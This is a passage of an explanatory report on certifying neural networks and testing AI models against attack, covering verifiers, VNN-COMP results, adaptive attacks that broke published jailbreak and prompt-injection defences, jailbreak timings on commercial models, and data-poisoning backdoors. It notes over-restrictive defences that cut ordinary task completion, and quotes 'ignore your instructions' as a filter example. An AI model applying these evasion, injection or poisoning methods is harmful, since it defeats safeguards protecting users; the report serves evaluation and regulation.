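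That slope can determine whether the proof succeeds. Suppose e = 0.6 and the requirement is only that y exceed 0.7. Both sums now range from −0.2 to 2.2, so both neurons are unstable. Lower lines with slope 0 give y ≥ 0, which is too weak to prove the requirement. Lower lines with slope 1 give y ≥ 2x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0.8, which proves it. The verifier α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, much as training searches for good weights.

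Bound propagation is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved if its arithmetic is exact. It is fast because it needs only a few passes through the network and runs well on graphics chips. But it is incomplete, so it may fail to determine whether a property holds, however long it runs. Each pair of lines adds some slack, which accumulates in a deep network until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

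### Branch-and-bound

The leading verifiers combine the two approaches. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a verifier that computes bounds for the whole problem and, if they are too loose, splits it into smaller problems and computes bounds for each. The proof is complete when the verifier has proved every part, but it can stop as soon as one part yields a counterexample.

The verifier can split the problem by dividing the range of an input. For e = 0.1, the simple interval bounds gave y ≥ 1.6. If the verifier cuts the range of x<sub>2</sub> into four equal pieces, the bound in each piece rises to 1.75, which proves that y stays above 1.7. Cutting the range of x<sub>1</sub> instead would not improve the overall bound, because the piece that contains x<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 would still have a bound of 1.6. Splitting inputs works well for the five quantities in ACAS Xu but badly for images, since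 halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values just once would produce 2<sup>3072</sup> pieces.

For images, verifiers usually split on unstable neurons. Suppose e = 0.6 and the requirement is now that y stay below 3.25. The upper lines give y ≤ 3.3, which narrowly fails, so the verifier splits:

- If the first neuron is inactive, y equals h<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 2.2. This case is finished.
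- If the first neuron is active, the bound is still 3.3, so the verifier also splits on the second neuron.
  - If the second neuron is inactive, y equals h<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 2.2.
  - If it is active, y = 2x<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 3.2.

All the bounds are below 3.25, so the requirement holds. The verifier needed three cases instead of four because it did not have to split the first one further. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, such savings determine whether the verifier finishes. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that the tree of cases grows exponentially, and that verifiers rely heavily on rules of thumb to choose splits and discard impossible cases.

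Each split also adds a constraint. If the first neuron is inactive, x<sub>1</sub> is no greater than x<sub>2</sub>, so y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> is at most 2x<sub>2</sub>, or 1.2, which is much tighter than 2.2. Ordinary bound propagation can't use such constraints because it bounds each neuron independently. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the new constraint to the bound and searches for the best multiple. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines β-CROWN with α-CROWN, has won the last two VNN-COMP contests.

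Researchers disagree about how much splitting is necessary. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents tighter bounds. On the paper's own benchmarks, they did better without splitting than strong verifiers did with it. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, keep the splitting but improve the upper bound on the true minimum of y, which is the lowest value the verifier has found at an actual input. Their verifier tightens this bound and the proved lower bound until they nearly meet, and it is much faster than mixed-integer solving on small images.

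### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. In this case, a solution is a counterexample, an input for which the property fails, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving them all.

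A VNN-COMP benchmark by Edoardo Manino shows why verifying neural networks is hard. It converts 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks. 3-SAT is an NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. Half of the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other half detects any input between 0 and 1. An input that satisfies the conditions using only 0s and 1s exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

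Computer scientists had long assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The result of Katz and colleagues stands because NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. But Fortnow notes that hardness results that assumed the hypothesis lose that support. So does any argument that used it to show that verification must take exponential time. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically make verifiers faster, because the 3-SAT puzzle translated from a network can be far larger than the network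 itself.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) takes a different approach. It builds a new classifier around the original network and proves robustness only for the new classifier. To classify a photo, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).

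Let pA be the probability that the original network gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label under every change whose size, in the Euclidean norm, is less than

> R = (σ / 2) × (inverse-normal(pA) − inverse-normal(pB))

Here inverse-normal(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. It is about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

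The formula is based on the most damage an attacker can do by moving the photo a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the photo, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. In the worst case, inverse-normal(pA) falls by d/σ and inverse-normal(pB) rises by d/σ. In the example, both reach 0 when d is 0.64, and each label then has half of the votes.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's structure, so the method works for networks of any size and type. The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve either. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines the guarantee for noise in general and applies it to the labels in a training set instead of the pixels of a photo.

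This guarantee is statistical because the developer has to estimate pA from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.9. At 99.9% confidence, a developer who certifies 10,000 photos should expect up to ten wrong certificates on average.

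The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. If a carmaker certifies the smoothed version but installs the original network because it needs one run per photo instead of 1,000, the certificate doesn't apply to the car. The radius of 0.64 is small when each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Turning 100 pixel values from white to black changes the image by a distance of 10, so stickers on a stop sign are far outside the radius.

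### What verifiers can do now

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, whose main track had 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers, none of them wrong. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The contest also included a deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, which shows how much the more elaborate methods add. It ran a standard attack, then tried bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Its weaker hardware explains some of the gap, though probably not most.

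Researchers propose the benchmarks and participants vote on which ones enter the main track, so the 94% is not the share of networks that verifiers can handle. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative. The table gives the winner's results, including some from the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

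| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Permitted changes | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 2026 | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part, 2026 | 60,000 to 262,000 | Mostly shifts of 5% to 40% in some measurements | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence filters, 2026 | 4,000 | Boxes around rephrased sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
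| Indoor object recognition, 2026 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photos in 100 classes, 2026 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to every pixel | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 2025 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, 2025 | 68,000 to 76,000 | One brightness step per pixel | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Road-sign classifiers, 2025 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 brightness steps per pixel | 0 | 43 | 2 |

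VGG16 is by far the largest network here, yet α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem involving it. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons the permitted changes make unstable, and very small changes leave most neurons stable. In the object-recognition benchmark, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre.

The mechanical part is the kind of problem that EASA and Collins Aerospace studied, and seven tools resolved all 62 questions about it. Verification seems ready for networks like this, which are modest in size and have physically meaningful inputs.

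Very small changes to a photo can fool the road-sign classifiers. The benchmark took three photos for each of three classifiers and tried five sizes of change, the smallest of which was a single brightness step out of 255. Only two questions went unanswered, so at least seven of the nine at the smallest size had a counterexample. Two of these classifiers read more than 95% of ordinary German test signs correctly. Their designers had restricted most of the weights to +1 or −1 to save energy and hadn't trained them specifically for robustness, so other classifiers may do better.

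Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because they multiply computed values together and use functions more complicated than ReLU. The two transformers in the benchmark have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. They classify about 60% of ordinary photos correctly. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger. The sentence filters use a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, but the proof covers only the tiny network that receives those numbers.

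### The price in accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify by including the bounds in its training, so that it learns weights for which the bounds stay tight. This method, called certified training, lowers the network's accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent networks. Certified accuracy is the share of photos for which the verifier proved that the network's classification is both correct and robust, so photos it couldn't decide don't count towards it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photos, and TinyImageNet has 200.

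| Photos | Permitted change per pixel, out of 255 | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
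| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of photos right. A classifier proven robust to changes of 8 steps makes roughly ten times as many errors on unaltered photos, which few carmakers would accept.

The unanswered cases also make the networks hard to compare. For changes of 2 steps, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard one's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so either could be more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, after using about 35 days of computing in total.

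For ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photos in 1,000 classes, the best-known guarantees come from randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' classifier had 67% accuracy on unaltered photos and a certified accuracy of 49% against changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used an image generator to remove the noise before classification, which raised accuracy on unaltered photos to about 83% and certified accuracy to 71%. The permitted change is again very small. Spread evenly over a standard ImageNet photo, a change of size 0.5 moves each pixel value by about a third of one brightness step.

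### How a proof can fail

The proofs for the toy network use exact numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A neuron that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 should output 1, but it outputs 0 if the computer works from left to right. It outputs 1 if the computer subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,000 before adding the 1.

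Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can systematically exploit floating-point errors. They efficiently found inputs that broke the guarantee for a trained network that an exact verifier had declared robust. They also designed networks whose weights made a bound-propagation verifier give wrong results. A dishonest supplier could use this second attack to get a bad model past a buyer's verification.

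In 2025 the contest organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, ran into a related problem. A counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They published two rankings, one that accepted a counterexample only if it worked exactly on their own machine, and one that allowed an error of a millionth. On 200 questions about small photos, the tool NNV came first in the strict ranking with 190 proofs, but last in the tolerant one because 19 of those proofs counted as wrong.

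The organisers compromised in 2026 by requiring a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs but allowing a small tolerance when checking whether it breaks the property. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns points but can't discredit another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that under any such rule, borderline results will still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

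Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The 2025 contest included a benchmark in which every property was false, with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs on it and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these under the strict ranking. The false proofs were apparently counted as errors under the tolerant ranking, since the two tools' totals of wrong answers rose by exactly 12 and 18. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer, including the winner, which gave one. Some wrong answers were invalid counterexamples, which do less harm than false proofs because anyone can detect them by running the network. Agate had 955 wrong answers, largely because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

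Some tools report a property as proved on weaker grounds. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports the property as proved if it finds no sign of a violation among them. Its developer describes this method as unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A buyer who sees the word "verified" on a product should therefore ask which tool produced the result and in which mode.

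Finally, a correct proof may concern a different network from the one in the product. Developers often compress a network before installing it, by storing its weights with fewer digits. Suppose compression changes the weights that multiply h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> in the toy network from 1 to 0.94. With e = 0.1, the lowest score drops from 1.8 to 1.692, which is below the required 1.7, so the network in the car no longer has the property that was proved for the original. Retraining, a software update or a change in how the camera resizes photos can have the same effect, so the developer has to verify the final version and repeat the verification after each change.

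### Proofs that another program can check

Verifier developers have responded to these failures in several ways. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is designed to keep its calculations on ordinary processors sound despite floating-point rounding. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within its computed bounds. A result outside the bounds reveals a bug, but ACT still gave ten wrong answers.

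The most promising reply is to make verifiers produce their proofs in a form that a separate program can check. For the toy network with e = 0.1, the proof consists of three inequalities:

> h<sub>1</sub> ≥ x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> ≥ x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0.9

Adding the first two gives y ≥ 2x<sub>1</sub>, and combining that with the third gives y ≥ 1.8. Anyone can confirm this without knowing how the verifier found it. For branch-and-bound, the proof is a list of cases with a short calculation like this for each, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility. A checker can be much simpler than a verifier because it doesn't have to search, so people have a realistic chance of finding all its bugs.

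This would also make it easier to trust a verifier like Vibecheck, since an outsider could check its proofs without reading code that an AI wrote. It would help with the distrust between buyers and suppliers too, because a supplier could hand over the proof along with the network. But the proofs can be very long, because a hard question may need a huge number of cases. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, though its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would also still be checking a mathematical description of the network, so the developer would need to argue separately that rounding in the real product cannot push the score below 1.7.

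## What adversarial testing can and cannot show

Verifiers cannot yet handle a network close to the size of a commercial language model, so the evidence that such a model resists attack comes from adversarial testing, in which people or programs attack the system and record what happens. Most of the legal frameworks accept this evidence. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing for the most capable models, and the draft standard prEN 18282 has a clause on it.

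A successful attack proves that the tested version of the system is vulnerable, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker, with certain knowledge and a certain budget, did not get past that version, according to whoever judged the replies. A test report that omits any of these details is hard to interpret.

### How testers look for attacks

The simplest test replays a fixed list of known attacks. Such a static test is easy to run and repeat, so it is good for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. But developers can train a model on the list, or on similar attacks, so a high score may show only that the model has learned the list.

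Automated search produces new attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe it as a loop. A program proposes some attacks, scores the system's response to each, selects the most promising and uses them to decide what to propose next. There are several ways to run this loop:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's weights which small change to the input would help the attacker most. They work very well on images but unreliably on text, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount and a word cannot.
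- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the best attacks so far, and keeps whichever new versions do better.

Human red teamers go through much the same loop by hand. They are slower, but they can think of an approach that nobody has programmed.

Any of these methods can be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a mail-reading agent has a filter that deletes any message containing the phrase "ignore your instructions". The filter would score perfectly on a static test made of messages with that phrase, but an attacker who knows about the filter would word the message differently.

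It is fair to tell testers how a defence works, because they have perhaps two weeks, while real attackers have as long as the product is on sale and can learn about the defence from leaks, published papers or the system's own replies. Cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work of 1883 that the enemy knows the design. OpenAI followed this principle when AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. It gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could probe others separately.

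### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers learned the importance of adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers. Standard attacks on these classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. Many defences made the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding randomness or a processing step with no gradient, an effect called gradient masking. The standard attacks then failed, and the defences' developers concluded that their classifiers were robust, but adversarial examples still existed that the attacks had not found.

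In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from a single leading conference, largely by replacing the step that blocked gradient-based attacks with a smooth approximation whose gradient they could follow. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), led by Florian Tramèr, broke thirteen more. Most of the papers proposing those defences had tried adaptive attacks, but had not aimed them at the weakest part of the defence. Also in 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of strong attacks. They measured lower robustness than earlier tests had found in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, according to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026).

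Researchers who test their own defence have a reason to stop attacking it once their attacks fail. Even when they try in good faith, they may be unable to think beyond the idea that led them to the defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found that the same mistake had returned with language models. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the results of the strongest automated attack on each defence. The model behind the filters was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

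| Kind of defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers remind the model what to trust or refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: 95% or more; RPO: 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector screens what goes into or comes out of the model | PromptGuard: 94%; Protect AI and Model Armor: 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
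| Secret knowledge | A hidden check relies on something the attacker supposedly does not know | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 95% |

The evolutionary search could query mail-reading and similar agents up to 800 times per scenario, but where it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker who can install the same agent could send it that many test emails in an afternoon.

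Tests of MELON show how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an instruction hidden in the material, and MELON blocks it. When the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, a search for injections succeeded 76% of the time against one model. Once the attacker had the paper and the code, the search soon found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

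The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the evolutionary search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. People did better partly because there were so many of them. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search had only one run per scenario and would probably have done better with several.

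These results are a strong reason to distrust a defence that only its developers have tested. They are weaker evidence about the best commercial products, partly because the researchers mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas companies stack several. GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack than the other models, with success rates between 47% and 81% across the seven defences tried on it. A standard attack template never worked on it, even with no defence, so anyone relying on that static test would have judged it perfectly safe. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have defeated the model too, which is plausible, but they did not show it. They also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because an injection cannot succeed against those designs in most of their scenarios.

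A test of resistance should also record how well the system does its job, because an agent that refuses to read any email would resist injection completely. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

### Deployed models in 2026

AISI's results are the best evidence on how much expert effort it takes to break a commercial model. In May 2024, basic attacks were enough to break the four models it tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers tried the same attack patterns five times in a row.

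Resistance has improved a lot since then in the areas where developers have focused their efforts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older one and more than seven hours for the newer one. AISI gives the same 40-fold difference in its trends report. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so some of the improvement may come from fixing one well-known vulnerability.

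The improvement is uneven. Davies describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for requests about biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that monitor the conversation, rather than to greater capability, since more capable models were only slightly more robust in a public competition. The team had still broken every model it had tried.

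Testers could still jailbreak leading AI systems in the first half of 2026. In February the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what is probably the same test and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agent tasks.

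It is hard to tell whether progress has stalled by comparing these six hours with the earlier model's seven, because the topic was different and the attackers have improved too. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, the red team develops more sophisticated attacks. The number of hours could therefore stay the same while both sides get much better.

Attackers without the institute's skills now have very different chances of success depending on the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind FAR.AI's July tests. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced red teamer also chose 500 combinations by hand. The table shows how many of these combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one of five domains.

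| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology even in Grok 4.5, although an earlier version had one. Their attacks were all static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's replies. This may help explain why the team also found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5, although AISI's specialists had found one.

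Developers' own reports show similar progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in automated tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The card also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these attacks still worked about one time in twelve. The jailbreak tests covered the model alone, without the product's additional safeguards.

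### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent attacks on an assistant and none succeeds. If each attack had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result would be

> (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>

If an attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no successes in 3,000 trials is about 5%. At any higher success rate, the tester would see at least one success more than 95% of the time. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when no trial succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3 divided by the number of trials.

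If people attack a popular product a million times a day, an upper limit of 0.1% on the success rate still allows about 1,000 successes a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the tester would need to run about three million attacks without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. Suppose the 3,000 attacks consist of 30 templates, each applied to 100 harmful requests. If a template that works on one request usually works on most of them, the test is closer to 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%.

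A faulty judge weakens the result further. When Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels, they found that the judges had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks. Random misses at that rate would raise the limit only from 0.1% to 0.13%. But if the judge always missed one kind of harmful reply, such as a recipe in a language it handles poorly, no number of trials would reveal those replies.

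The biggest weakness is that the limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. It doesn't cover a new kind of attack, because the test didn't measure how often that attack works. It can also fail when attackers make a different selection from the old techniques. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random combinations of 67 techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's combinations of the same techniques. Similarly, Talluri describes tests in which 16 image classifiers faced nine kinds of attack and did worse than random guessing if the tester counted only the most damaging attack.

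Attackers can also try again. If each injection has an independent 0.21% chance of working, someone who sends 1,000 has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so measuring the effect of repetition directly is better. The security company Gray Swan did this for OpenAI with 1,810 selected injections. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% and the 99.79% come from different tests, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% would underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

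### Can a provider meet the duty by passing tests?

There is an argument that no test result could ever satisfy a legal duty of resilience like the one in Article 15. It goes as follows:

1. The duty concerns attacks that people will make after the system goes on sale.
2. A test covers only the attacks that the tester made.
3. Attackers choose their methods after studying the system, so their attacks are not a random sample of the kind the tester used.
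4. Passing the test therefore sets no limit on how often later attacks will succeed.
5. A provider satisfies the duty only if it can show such a limit.
6. So a provider cannot satisfy the duty by passing tests.

The first three statements seem right, and the twelve broken defences illustrate the third. The fourth is true if "limit" means a statistical bound like the 0.1% above. But tests can still provide weaker, useful evidence. If twenty specialists who know the design spend a month trying to break an assistant and fail, an ordinary user is unlikely to break it in an evening. This is a judgement about skill and effort, and it may be wrong, but engineers and courts routinely rely on such judgements.

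The fifth statement is the weakest because Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of resilience rather than resistance to every attack, and a system can meet that requirement even though some attacks will succeed. The argument therefore works against a provider that points to a perfect score on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, but not against one that hired capable attackers, told them how the defence worked and can show how much effort they needed.

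### Cost-to-break

Security engineers have long measured protection by the time and resources needed to defeat it. Under a common American rating, TL-30, a safe has to withstand 30 minutes of work by skilled testers with ordinary hand and power tools. This rating is useful to a shop whose alarm brings a guard within 20 minutes. Cryptographers similarly choose keys long enough that trying every possible key would take more computing power than any attacker could plausibly have.

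Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence which can be broken within a day on a cluster of graphics chips does not offer cryptographic security. That is correct, but most everyday security measures do not meet that standard either. Needing a cluster for a day would deter a casual attacker but not an intelligence agency, so whether the defence is adequate depends on the threat model.

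The comparison with safes has an important limit, because a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next, whereas a universal jailbreak works for anyone who gets a copy of it. The first attacker has to do the work of finding it, but later attackers need almost no effort until the developer fixes the problem.

The cost of an attack is also hard to measure. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $719, or $102 if the attacker screened each candidate on eight requests before testing it fully. Wherever they found no universal jailbreak, they gave the cost as more than $14,200. That figure is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 in biology because it reflects how much testing they did, not how strong each model's safeguards are. It also applies only to an attacker who uses their tools,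 and a few hours of a specialist's time may well be cheaper.

### Which measure suits a regulator

The success rate is the easiest measure to compute and compare. It works well for checking that a new version is no worse than the last, and for threats that arrive in bulk, such as hostile emails sent to thousands of agents. It is a poor pass mark for a whole product, because the provider can get a better rate by choosing weaker attacks. A regulator that uses it should at least specify the attacks and the number of attempts, or have an outsider choose them.

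Attacker hours are a closer measure of what a duty of resilience requires. A regulator could require, for example, that three outside specialists with full knowledge of the defence each spend 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and fail to find one. The result would depend on who the specialists are and what they already know, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The requirement would also need regular revision, since automated tools keep reducing the hours an attack takes. But a provider would find it much harder to pass by choosing convenient test cases.

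Time to patch measures how long a known attack keeps working. A regulator can check it from dated records without assuming anything about future attackers. But it covers only reported attacks, and a quick patch may block an attack's exact wording without blocking close variants.

Attacker hours and time to patch are most informative together, as with the safe and the guard. Suppose one team attacks an assistant around the clock and starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer has fixed the last one. The share of time during which it has a working jailbreak is then

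> time to patch ÷ (time to find + time to patch)

If a testing team needs 10 hours to find each jailbreak and the developer takes 30 days to fix it, the team has a working jailbreak 99% of the time. If another assistant takes only 5 hours to break but its developer fixes each jailbreak within a day, the figure drops to 83%, despite the weaker safeguards. To bring it below half, a developer has to fix each jailbreak faster than attackers can find the next one. Current models take hours to break, so developers would have to patch them within hours.

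A regulator would also need to know how serious each jailbreak is, since one that produces a single vague answer matters less than one that works on every request. Kumari reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has published a first framework for rating the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. The framework could give regulators and companies a common scale, although regulators would presumably want someone other than the developer to apply it.

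For a hosted assistant or a mail-reading agent, the best requirement is probably a minimum number of hours of expert testing before sale and a maximum time to patch afterwards, with attack success rates published so that buyers can compare products. If a model's weights are published, however, patches can't reach the copies people have already downloaded, so the only protection is the difficulty of the first successful attack.

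## Resisting changes to training data and weights

A tampered model may still pass every test that adversarial testers think to run. How well a developer can resist tampering depends heavily on the attacker, who might be a stranger who posts text on the web, a contractor who trains the model, or someone who has downloaded the weights.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Anyone who supplies some of a model's training examples can influence its weights. An attacker who mislabels thousands of photos will make a classifier worse, but the developer will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's output only when the input contains a trigger.

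Suppose a carmaker trains its sign classifier on 50,000 photos, and an attacker has slipped in 100 photos of stop signs with a small blue square on them, labelled "80 km/h". The classifier can fit these photos by linking the blue square to "80 km/h". No other photo contains the square, so learning this link doesn't reduce its accuracy on the other photos. When the carmaker tests the classifier on 10,000 ordinary photos, it scores as well as one trained without the attacker's photos.

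Developers of language models are exposed to this attack because they collect much of their training text from the public web.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of the training data. That would protect large models, since 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens is 260 million tokens, a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

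They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the amount of clean text. Training every combination three times produced 72 models.

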